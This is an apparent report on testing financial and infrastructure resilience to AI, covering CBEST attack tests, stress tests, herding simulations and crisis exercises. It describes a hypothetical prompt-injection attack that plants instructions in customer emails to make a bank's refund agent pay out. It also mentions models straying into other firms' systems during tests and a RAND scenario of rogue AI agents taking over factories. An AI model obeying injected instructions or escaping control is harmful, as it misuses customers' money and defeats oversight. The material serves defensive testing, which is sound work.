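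A CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average. If the length of task that AI can reliably complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI measured, it will grow roughly four- to sixfold over that time. A scenario that was realistic when the researchers wrote it could therefore be too easy by the time the firm agrees its repairs. The researchers can reduce this problem by updating the scenarios during the attack. The regulators could also add a short final test in which the attackers repeat their successful techniques as fast as they can, because a security team that catches a slow intruder in the ninth week may not cope with 200 attempts in an afternoon.

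CBEST also reveals little about recovery. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in October that it was no longer enough to assume attackers would not get through. The Bank is working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, which uses separate systems to run core services if the main ones are compromised. The attackers in a CBEST test stop before they do damage, so nobody has to switch to those systems, and the test can't show how quickly they would restore payments.

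### A search of government code

In 2026 the British government's cyber coordination centre tried a cheaper way of using frontier models to look for weaknesses. It ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used the models to examine their public code, with help from specialists at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The government publishes much of its code by default, so attackers can read it too.

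The teams got access to the models and built their own tools. One team passed each body of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a suspected flaw after finding a backup mechanism. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had a model investigate the results, including whether several small flaws could be combined in an attack. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model.

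In a month, the teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. One critical finding was that an outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change and make the government's automated system run their instructions. That could have exposed the passwords and access keys the system used. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

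The £32 leaves out most of the cost, because people had to check the findings and write the fixes. In the first team, a person checked every line. Some of the findings were already known and under control, but the published account doesn't include how many, how many were critical, or how many of the models' suggestions people had to reject. No comparison group used conventional scanners alone, so it isn't clear how many of the 407 those scanners would have found.

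The government concluded that the way a team uses a model matters more than which model it uses. Mondaq's *Frontier AI and Cyber Resilience* reports that financial firms told the FCA much the same thing about the tools and controls around their models. The CritBench results for simulated substations also fit this conclusion, since adding tools reversed the ranking of two models. But the government's teams differed in staff and code as well as methods, so the pilot is weak evidence for it. Giving every team the same code would be a fairer test.

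Searching code can show that a flaw exists, but unlike a CBEST test, it can't show whether an attacker could reach an important service through the flaw or whether anyone would notice. Its large advantage for AI testers is that a model that only reads code can't do much harm. A model attacking a live bank might stray into another company's systems, as models did in this year's incidents, and a live network can't be isolated the way a cyber range can.

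The second phase will bring in more departments and models and move on to private code. Public code had gone through extensive checks before publication, so private code may contain more flaws. Departments will also have to decide how much private code to show the companies that supply the models.

### Finding enough testers

At 13 tests a year, testing 130 organisations once would take a decade. Testing them every three years, the longest standard interval under DORA, would take about 43 tests a year. Each CBEST test needs a certified manager to lead the threat research, and a certified manager and a certified specialist for the attack, so the supply of qualified people limits any expansion.

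The NCSC has announced two schemes that could increase the supply of security testing (Rowe, *Cyber Resilience Test, Simulation schemes*). Under Cyber Adversary Simulation, the NCSC approves companies to test how well an organisation prevents, detects and responds to simulated attacks. The intended customers include operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, which could hire testers the NCSC had already vetted. The Cyber Resilience Test Facilities are a national network of approved laboratories where suppliers can demonstrate that their products withstand attack.

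A national AI testbed could use a similar division of labour. A laboratory would test an alarm assistant once for all its buyers, and approved attackers would test how each utility had installed it. The approval would have to cover new skills, because an expert at breaking into office networks may never have tried to mislead a language model.

### How much an attack test proves

A successful attack on a live system is hard to dispute. A bank's managers can't dismiss it by saying that the test left out some safeguard, as they could with a replica. The test shows which account or connection let the attacker in, so the weakness can be fixed. It can also find weaknesses that no replica would include, such as an undocumented modem.

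A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the team had limited time and a few scenarios, and another team might have found a way in. The results also go out of date. A bank that changes its software every week will have a different network by the time its report is final. One commentator quoted in Professional Security Magazine's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST assessments "limited point in time assessments" that should add to a firm's own testing.

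Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the attackers tried, whether the firm left out its weakest system, or whether the repairs worked. Publishing a bank's weaknesses would be worse, but regulators could publish more aggregate results, such as the median time before a security team noticed the attack.

### Testing AI agents inside a firm

According to rationals, Breeden said in June that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that 52% of finance firms were already experimenting with AI agents. CBEST could cover such an agent today if it supported an important service. But in an ordinary attack test, the testers would mostly try to break into it like any other software, while an attacker might do better by persuading it to do what they want.

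Suppose a bank has an agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds of up to £500. The control group would need a list of everything the agent can read and do, and the accounts it uses. The threat researchers would look for ways an outsider could get text to the agent, which is easy here because anyone can send an email.

The attackers would then have to repeat each attack many times. If a hidden instruction worked 2% of the time, a single email would probably fail, and the bank might conclude its system was safe. Someone who sent 100 emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one refund, if the attempts were independent. With 10,000 emails, the expected loss would be £100,000.

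These refunds would be real, so the attackers should send them to accounts the bank controls, under a cap that the agent can't change. They could make most of their repeated attempts on a copy of the agent and use the live system only for the few attacks that worked. The live test would show whether the cap held, whether anyone noticed the odd refunds, and whether the bank's records identified the agent and the email that caused them.

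CBEST's malicious insider scenario, where testers may work from a real employee's profile and device, would also be useful here because an agent can stand in for the employee. Testers could take over the agent's account to see how far its access extends. They could also have the agent make an ordinary mistake, such as refunding the same customer 300 times, to find out whether the security team responds to a malfunction or only to evidence of a crime.

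The test should continue after someone discovers the problem. Staff would have to stop the agent without knowing which of its recent decisions were sound, and clear the queue of refunds by hand. Cutting off the agent's account might also stop other software that shares it. A&O Shearman points out that containing an attack can itself push a service outside its impact tolerance. The testers should therefore measure how long refunds take without the agent and compare that time with the tolerance. A normal CBEST test doesn't do this.

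The safety team at the agent's supplier might spot the attack and block the bank's account, which would be useful to know but would end the test early. The bank could bring one person from the supplier into the control group, as CBEST already allows for outsourced systems, and get written permission for the attack.

Even this version would test only one bank. If 20 banks used the same model to handle refunds and all had to switch it off on the same morning, a bank that could have coped if it were the only one affected might find that the others had already hired the temporary staff it was counting on. Nobody can safely stage that on live systems, so regulators have to estimate the effect with a stress test.

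## Stress tests and market simulations

A stress test estimates how an institution or a whole system would fare under a severe scenario set in advance. Participants calculate how the scenario would affect them, with no real attack or outage. Regulators can therefore examine, without disrupting customers, what would happen if 20 banks lost the same AI model at once. The results are unreliable if the scenario or the calculations are poor, as bank supervisors found between 2009 and 2011.

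### How a bank stress test works

Regulators mainly use stress tests to check whether a bank has enough capital, which absorbs losses before the bank becomes unable to repay its depositors and lenders. They set the same scenario for every bank, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and prescribe a common method for estimating the losses it would cause.

Suppose a bank has £1,000 billion of assets and £120 billion of capital. In the scenario it loses £70 billion on bad loans and earns £20 billion from its ordinary business, so its capital falls to £70 billion, or 7% of the original assets. If the regulators' minimum is 8%, the bank has to find another £10 billion. (Real tests weight the assets by risk.)

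The regulators publish the results and require banks that fall short to raise capital or shrink. The Bank of England still publishes results for each bank, as in its *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025). Banks need a common scenario and method because a bank that designed its own test would probably choose a recession it could survive.

### The tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years. In May they published the estimates for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors. Nine of the ten met the requirement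 by the November deadline.

The scenario was not especially harsh. Its "more adverse" version assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. Investors believed the results anyway, probably because they could see each bank's estimated losses by type of loan, and because the government was ready to put money into any bank that failed the test.

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a harsher test of its own and told those two banks to raise €18.5 billion.

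The European supervisors ran another stress test in July 2011, covering 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably. That October, the Belgian state bought Dexia's Belgian business, and three governments agreed to guarantee the bank's borrowing.

The supervisors' stress test had left out a default by a European government, the event investors feared most. It applied losses mainly to the government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds for the long term. It also measured capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions stopped lending to it. In December 2011 the European regulator valued the bonds at market prices, set a much higher minimum for capital, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion.

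The organisers of an AI stress test could make the mistake of leaving out an awkward scenario, such as a month without a supplier on which the government itself depends. They could also count the firms that have a written fallback instead of estimating how long customers would wait. A result of 84 passes out of 91 in the middle of a crisis should have made people suspect that the test was too easy.

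Judging whether an AI scenario is severe enough is also harder, because no country has been through a long national AI outage. Testers could instead lengthen the outage until services exceed their impact tolerances, then publish how long the services lasted. Knowing that six of ten banks would exceed their tolerances by the third day is useful regardless of how likely a three-day outage is.

The action required after a financial stress test is harder to carry over to operational tests. New capital covers losses of any kind, but Wiles reports in *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* that the Bank of England found capital does not mitigate the effects of an operational disruption. A bank with an extra £10 billion still can't make payments while its systems are down. An operational stress test therefore has to lead to specific repairs, which are harder for a regulator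 to prescribe and check than a sum of money.

### How firms' reactions amplify a shock

An ordinary stress test examines banks one at a time, so it can miss the harm banks cause one another when each responds sensibly to stress. The Bank of England designed its system-wide exploratory scenario to look for this harm. About 50 firms took part in the first one, launched in June 2023, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. The Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world.

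The Bank designed a ten-day market shock that combined features of two recent crises. In the scenario, interest rates on British government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 pension fund crisis. The extra interest that companies pay on their bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaulted.

In the first round, each firm estimated its losses and reported what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, allowed for firms not taking part, and compared what the firms expected of one another. In the second round, the Bank told participants where their expectations clashed, made the scenario harsher to reflect their combined reactions, and asked again how they would respond.

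Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for extra security when a trade loses money. Many planned to borrow cash against their government bonds. The banks could have lent it but were unwilling to lend as much as these firms expected. Each side's plan looked reasonable by itself, and testing only one side would have missed the gap.

The corporate bond market seized up because too many firms tried to sell at once. Some of the sellers were pension schemes, which needed cash to top up the funds they use to match their future pension payments. Those funds were rebuilding their safety buffers, which regulators had raised after the 2022 crisis. The higher buffers made the funds safer but moved some of the pressure into the corporate bond market.

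The Bank based the exercise on the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash against government bonds. By late 2024 the funds were large borrowers, so the same scenario might have ended worse. The firms also reported what they thought they would do, and managers may act differently when they are frightened.

The two-round method would suit the example of 20 banks that all have to switch off the same refund agent. Suppose each handles 10,000 refunds a day and plans to replace the agent with 200 temporary staff, who can process 50 each. In the first round, every bank reports that it would cope, because none has allowed for the other 19 hiring at the same time. The regulator adds up the plans and finds that the banks want 4,000 people from agencies that can supply 1,500. In the second round, it tells each bank to expect only 75. Each can then process 3,750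 refunds a day and has a backlog of 18,750 after three days, so a new customer would wait five days.

The Bank of England is now running a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, where companies borrow and raise money outside the public exchanges. In the scenario, set out in the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), AI is a cause of financial losses. Investors mark down software companies that they expect AI to disrupt, while expensive energy and scarce hardware slow AI's development. Shares in British technology companies fall by 50%, compared with 35% for the whole market. The exercise has 46 participants, and the Bank expects to publish the final report in 2027. Interim results were nearly ready in mid-November, according to Trading Center's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (2026).

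### Stress tests of operational failure

The Bank's other relevant test, the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (until recently called the cyber stress test), assumes that systems have already failed. It examines how disruption at some firms could threaten the stability of the whole financial system.

| | Bank capital test | System-wide scenario | Operational stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
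| What goes wrong | A recession causes losses | A market shock makes many firms sell or stop lending | Payments or other services stop or become unreliable |
| Who takes part | Large banks | Banks, insurers, pension schemes and funds | Important financial firms, in rotation |
| What participants work out | Their losses and remaining capital | Their own reactions, then their response to everyone else's | How they would respond, recover and limit the harm |
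| What the Bank publishes | Results for each bank | Combined results and conclusions | Common findings |

*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, helped by an insider, changes payees' details at two firms at once, sending everyday payments to the wrong accounts. Staff confirm the attack outside office hours. Firms worked through their responses on paper. The Bank did not pass or fail them because this kind of test was still new.

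One lesson was that firms should plan to limit the harm as well as restore the service. A bank that can't pay people's wages on time could extend their overdrafts or hand out emergency cash, if it had a process that could handle large numbers of customers. Firms also needed a reliable copy of the payment records before they could restart. The same would be true if an AI refund agent had been making subtle mistakes for a week, even with no attacker involved.

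The Financial Policy Committee relaxed its tolerance for payments after this round. It now accepts that hurrying to pay on the due date can do more harm than paying late, and that a firm may be unable to recover before its supplier does.

The 2024 round covered large payments and trades between financial firms, using three versions of the scenario: a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), some participants chose not to process any transactions during the disruption. Some feared a partial record would be harder to sort out afterwards, and others thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting urgent payments first. The FCA replied that processing payments strictly in order, whatever the consequences, was more likely to break the rules. Correcting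 this misreading took a few workshops and a letter, whereas in a real attack it could have held up payments that other firms urgently needed.

Disconnection was another difficulty. When one firm suspects an intruder, the firms connected to it may cut their links to protect themselves, and if enough do, payments stop even though most systems are healthy. The Bank wants firms to find out whether they could keep a reduced connection instead. Utilities and hospitals that share an AI supplier would face the same choice, and they might keep the AI assistant connected but let it only read data, not act on it.

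The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that the round launched in April 2026 covers the failure of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. Unregulated companies can join as observers and advisers, which would let an AI supplier take part. However, participation is voluntary even for the banks, and the 2022 findings include no figures for how long firms would have taken to recover. They show outsiders what firms found difficult, but not whether the system would have stayed within the committee's tolerance.

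The European Central Bank has tested more banks. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* describes a test in which 109 banks faced an attack on the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them underwent a closer assessment. The ECB test provides better evidence of how individual banks compare, while the British rounds are better at revealing how firms interfere with one another.

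### The frontier-AI scenario planned for 2027

The Bank announced the frontier-AI scenario for its 2027 operational test in its Financial Stability Report of 26 November 2026. Business Quarter reports that the test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

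The Bank has not publicly set out the scenario in detail, but the emphasis so far is on attackers who use AI. In August Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to the G20 countries as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border risks. He urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). The November report also drew on recent outages at Microsoft and Google to warn against depending on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

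A scenario that covers only attackers will leave out the firms' own AI. The cloud round may be a reasonable stand-in for an AI supplier going offline, because the firm knows it has lost a service, but it is a poor one for a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers. A frontier-AI scenario could include such a model, for example one whose supplier releases an update that makes fraud checks at eight banks approve too many transactions. Participants would have to work out how many days would pass before anyone noticed, and whether one bank would warn the others.

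The timetable is also a problem, as it is for CBEST. If the 2027 round follows the 2026 calendar, its findings will appear in summer 2028, about 15 months after launch, when AI attackers will probably be much stronger. The Bank could allow for this by asking participants how they would respond to several strengths of attack, such as two firms hit in a week, then ten in a day, so that some of the answers would still be useful when published.

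### Whether AI needs its own stress test

The 2027 plan partly addresses criticism from the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank. Earlier in the year, the committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

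Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge and listed the Bank's existing work, including surveys, joint groups with industry and two published scenarios in which attackers use AI. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, but said the Bank would add AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests, and use its own analysis of possible AI futures to make sure its broader stress tests covered a wide enough range.

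There is a good case for the Bank's choice. Customers whose payments have stopped need the same remedies whether the cause is an AI attacker, a flood or a bad software update, so a separate test would repeat most of the work and take up the time of the same few specialists at each firm. According to the Bank's evidence that spring, financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system. A test of AI-driven market shocks would have required firms to predict the behaviour of agents that most of them did not have.

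The committee argues that adding a scenario to an existing test tends to change little besides the narrative. If the Bank replaces "a criminal group" with "an AI agent" and the firms give the same answers, nobody learns anything about AI. A dedicated test would make the Bank examine what is distinctive about AI, such as many firms relying on one model or agents reacting within seconds. Waiting for widespread adoption is also risky, because the Bank itself expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". By June, more than half of finance firms were experimenting with agents. If supervisors had waited for proof that banks were in trouble before designing the 2009 test, they would have had no test ready.

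In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a wider test. A week later, on 28 October, the Chancellor asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to consider the risks from frontier models and AI agents and to build on the system-wide exercise, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

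The Bank has now committed to an AI scenario, but it will be part of an existing test and will cover operational disruption. The MPs had asked about market shocks, and as of December 2026 the Bank has not publicly announced a test of those. The Bank's approach seems right for operational failures, where the cause makes little difference to the recovery. The MPs have the better argument on markets, because a firm can't report on a questionnaire how its AI agents would react to other firms' agents. Observing that requires running the agents together.

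### Trading agents that herd

According to Breeden's letter, the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to learn under what conditions AI trading agents would herd, meaning that they buy or sell together and make a price swing worse.

In a simulation of this kind, researchers give each agent some money, some holdings and an objective, then release a piece of news. The agents place their orders, and a formula turns the orders into a new price. The agents see the new price and may trade again, and this repeats until the selling stops. An agent built on a language model may respond differently each time, so researchers have to repeat the run hundreds of times.

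A simplified example shows why similarity matters. Ten funds each hold £10 billion of the same shares. Each will sell £1 billion if the price falls by a set percentage, its trigger. Every £10 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%. Bad news then causes a 2% fall. If all ten funds have a trigger of 2%, they all sell, and the price falls another 1%. If their triggers are 2%, 3%, 4% and so on up to 11%, only one fund sells. The price falls another 0.1%, which is not enough to reach the next trigger, so the selling stops. The further loss on the funds' combined £100 billion is about £1 billion in the first case and £100 million in the second.

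Different triggers don't always help, though. If the ten funds' triggers run from 2.0% to 2.9% in steps of 0.1%, and each sale lowers the price by exactly enough to set off the next, all ten funds sell. The selling continues as long as each sale moves the price at least as far as the next trigger.

| Effect of £10 billion of sales | Triggers | Funds that sell | Further fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All at 2% | 10 | 1% |
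| 1% | 2% to 11%, 1 point apart | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% to 2.9%, 0.1 points apart | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | All at 2% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 2% to 11%, 1 point apart | 10 | 10% |

In the last two rows, the market has few buyers and the same sales move the price ten times as far, and widely spaced triggers no longer make any difference. In the Bank's first system-wide exercise, buyers of company bonds became scarce just when firms needed to sell, so a simulation that assumes normal trading conditions could make a group of agents look much safer than it is.

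Real agents may have no fixed trigger, and testing them one at a time would not reveal herding. Suppose each of ten agents sells £1 billion in 10% of runs in response to a certain rumour. If they decide independently, all ten will sell about once in 10 billion runs. If they share a model and always reach the same decision, all ten will sell in one run out of ten. Average sales are £1 billion in both cases, and each fund's own tests would show the same 10%, so only a joint simulation could tell the two groups apart.

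The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Ten copies of one model with identical instructions would probably herd more than real funds, which have different data, limits and clients. If the researchers wrote ten different sets of instructions, they might understate the herding. A better test would let firms connect the agents they actually use to a shared simulated market, where the regulator would see their orders but not their strategies. The researchers could check the price formula by replaying a past episode, such as the 2022 pension fund crisis.

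Breeden's letter suggests that the work could also look at remedies, such as designing agents' objectives to take account of public policy. An agent might accept a slightly worse price to sell more slowly when a market is falling. But a fund whose agent holds back while others sell will lose money to them, so few firms would adopt such an objective unless their competitors had to do the same. A simulation could estimate how many funds would need to adopt it to make a difference.

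The Bank has not publicly reported results from this work. Even good results would not cover how the people supervising the agents behave. In a real market, a trader might see the price dropping and switch the agent off within a minute, or might spend an hour finding out who is allowed to do so. If ten traders switched off their agents at once, the market might lose buyers as well as sellers. Measuring how long these decisions take requires rehearsals with the people who would make them.

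## Exercises that rehearse people and institutions

In an exercise, people and organisations respond to an invented incident as if it were real. Observers can time the decisions that firms only describe in a stress test. Power companies, banks and governments have run large exercises for decades, and some later faced disasters much like the ones they had rehearsed.

### How a large exercise works

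The organisers first set a few objectives that an observer can score, such as "the control room tells the neighbouring utility within 30 minutes that it has switched to manual", rather than something as vague as "improve coordination". They then write a scenario that forces players to attempt each objective, and divide the scenario into timed events called injects. An inject might be a screen of false alarms, an invented news report, or a phone call from someone playing a hospital manager. A control team sends the injects on schedule, and can add or delay some if the players are faster or slower than expected.

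For the utility whose AI assistant ranks alarms, part of the schedule might look like this.

| Time | Event | Who receives it | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The assistant stops responding in a storm | Control-room shift | Minutes until someone starts sorting alarms by hand |
| 18:20 | The supplier's notice gives no repair time | Duty manager | Who decides how long to wait |
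| 19:10 | A neighbouring utility asks whether this is an attack | Duty manager | The answer, and who approved it |
| 20:00 | A hospital's backup generator fails | Control-room shift | Whether the hospital moves up the order for repairs |
| 21:30 | The assistant returns, but the supplier can't explain the fault | Shift and managers | Who decides to trust it again, and why |

After the exercise, the organisers compare the observers' notes with the objectives and write an after-action report. Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and someone to check that it is done. The Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2026 report* (2026), on a desktop exercise in New Zealand, lists separate recommendations for the participants, the power system operator and the Authority itself.

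In a tabletop exercise, players discuss what they would do. It takes a few hours and managers will attend, so it is an easy way to find out when two people each think the other is in charge. But if a manager says "we would switch to manual", the exercise does not test whether the staff on shift could do it.

In an operational rehearsal, people carry out the actual work. SIFMA, a US securities industry trade association, runs one every October. PostTrade 360 describes a round in which exchanges, clearing agencies, payment platforms and data providers operated from backup sites, and some simulated whole trading days. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026) covers the latest. These tests are good evidence that the backups connect to one another, but weaker evidence about a surprise failure, since everyone has time to prepare.

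SIFMA rehearses decisions in separate exercises. Quantum Dawn VIII, held in November 2025, had nearly 1,000 participants and combined a Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a firm the whole market relies on, and a state-backed cyberattack (SIFMA, 2026). The organisers wanted participants to face more problems than they had people to handle.

### GridEx and Cyber Storm

GridEx is the largest security exercise for the North American electricity industry. A branch of NERC, the grid standards body, has organised it every two years since 2011. In the latest round, GridEx VIII, organisations rehearsed their emergency plans simultaneously on 18 and 19 November 2025, and a tabletop exercise followed on the 20th (American Public Power Association, 2025). More than 370 organisations took part, up from about 250 in 2023. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military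 threats (RTO Insider, *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026). In March 2026, NERC published lessons from the exercise and recommendations for the industry, other infrastructure sectors and governments (American Public Power Association, 2026).

The 2023 round of GridEx had more than 15,000 participants, including people from gas and telecoms companies, who had to restore the grid after severe simulated cyber and physical attacks (NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*). Control centres send each other live readings through a shared protocol, and Inside Cybersecurity's *Industry-led 'GridEx' cyber exercise reveals need for improved system resilience* (2024) reports that, after the exercise, NERC told the industry to look for ways to make that exchange more resilient and to consider the effects of losing it entirely. An AI assistant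 that used another centre's readings would lose them too, perhaps without warning its operators.

Daily Energy Insider reports that executives from the 2023 tabletop met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, and that several companies had begun to act on them. That is better follow-up than most exercises get. But growing participation shows only that more companies want to rehearse. To show that companies are improving, NERC would have to publish something like the median time to restore power in comparable scenarios.

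Cyber Storm, the US government's national cyberattack exercise, began in February 2006 with more than 100 organisations. Later rounds have had around 2,000 participants, who mostly take part from their own workplaces. The 2020 exercise simulated attacks on basic internet services, such as the system that turns website names into addresses. The 2022 exercise simulated ransomware and data theft in both industrial control systems and office networks.

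The main lesson of the first round, which is still relevant, was that players generally coped well with a single attack but treated most incidents as separate events and had trouble recognising that attacks on different sectors were connected. A shared AI fault could be even harder to recognise, because a hospital with odd schedules and a utility with odd alarm rankings have no ordinary reason to call each other. Organisers could test this by giving five organisations one symptom each of the same faulty model and timing how long they take to work out the common cause.

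Players can also break the rules. In the first Cyber Storm, some participants attacked the computers running the game, and the organisers had to tell everyone to stop, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press.

### The British financial simulations

Britain's financial authorities and firms rehearse together in a series of exercises called SIMEX. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England set up with the industry in 2015, now develops and runs it.

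| Round | Scenario | Format |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | A broad cyberattack, then a long outage at a globally important bank | 29 firms and market infrastructures, one live day and a slower written exercise |
| November 2022 | A major operational disruption | 50 regulated firms, two days |
| Autumn 2024 | An infrastructure failure that requires the whole sector to shut down and restart | Firms and authorities together |
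| October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Industry-wide simulation |

In the 2018 exercise, players responded in real time on 9 November and later worked through the effects of the long outage at a slower pace (Bank of England, *Sector Simulation Exercise*, 2019). This format is worth copying because a one-day exercise can't reproduce the third week of an outage, when staff are exhausted and backlogs are large. One aim of the exercise was to test the framework firms and authorities use to coordinate (Data Protection Report, 2019). The same framework was a key part of the restart rehearsed in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

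The October 2026 scenario came close to real events. In *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, King (2026) reported on 20 October that customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were having problems. The Bank had aligned its 2026 stress test with this year's simulation, so it could compare what firms calculated on paper, what they did in the rehearsal and what happened in the outage for similar events. If a firm estimated two hours to switch to a backup and took six in October, supervisors should trust its other estimates less.

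Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part in a tabletop exercise on a severe cloud outage that Singapore's central bank hosted in November 2024 (Vixio's *Big Tech, APAC Central Banks Take Part In Cloud Disruption Simulation*, 2024). AI suppliers would be just as useful in such exercises, because only they can say which customers they would reconnect first.

According to Business Quarter, the authorities plan another exercise for December 2026, on coordinating their responses to several frontier-AI incidents at once. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), wrote in a July letter to the Treasury Committee that future testing should examine whether existing coordination would be adequate if AI left less time to contain an attack. In an earlier international exercise described by the U.S. Department of the Treasury, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed responding to a cyberattack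 on every G7 country.

Simultaneous incidents are hard to handle mainly because they all require the same few people. The organisers could start with one incident, add another every 30 minutes, and record when decisions start to slow. They could also include an outage with no attacker, to see how long authorities spend looking for one. Bailey warns that AI will find so many software flaws that firms may have to install fixes much faster, and that rushed fixes could cause outages by themselves.

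Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, said on 1 December that in a recent simulation by the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab, many plans designed in isolation "fell apart when put into practice" (Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*). Some firms could not be confident that essential services would survive, partly because they had not properly tested their suppliers. In an exercise that the lab held with the Ministry of Defence, about 120 leaders faced false satellite-navigation signals, several damaged undersea cables and a cyberattack on a site where a cable comes ashore. Firms often did not realise how many dependencies they shared, including satellites and public databases (Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin*, 2026), which may help explain why the plans failed.

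### Exercises about AI

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of an exercise about AI itself. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, investigators attribute the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

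RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, for two hours each time.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

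That is 50 players, 17 of them with government experience, and 11 of those 17 played in the last run.

The players could not determine who was responsible, and nearly everything else depended on that. They wanted to mobilise forces to deter China around Taiwan if it had attacked, but they wanted its help if the attacker was a terrorist group or a rogue AI, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. They also did not know whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how much harm the shutdowns would do. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

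They did identify steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also asked for backup systems and for communications that would still work if an AI had compromised the phone network.

This is useful evidence about which questions a government should answer beforehand, but poor evidence about what a government would do. The players had two hours and chose among options the organisers had prepared, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND's notetakers also decided which parts of the discussion mattered. The scenario was extreme, though part of it now looks less remote because OpenAI took longer to notice the Hugging Face break-in than RAND's fictional investigators took to explain the attack in the scenario.

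RAND suggests giving players in future exercises new abilities, such as rapid attribution, to see how much they help. Groups with and without the ability could play the same scenario. With only two groups of each kind, though, one forceful player could account for the whole difference, so RAND would need many more runs.

US officials held a joint simulation with AI companies in June 2024 and a second that September. The exercises led to a government playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook's value depends on whether companies would report an embarrassing incident to the government on the first day.

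### Two disasters that officials had rehearsed

In July 2004 officials from 50 local, state, federal and volunteer organisations met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm had winds of 120 miles an hour and its surge came over the levees around New Orleans. More than a million people left their homes, and the storm destroyed over 500,000 buildings. Thirteen months after the exercise, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

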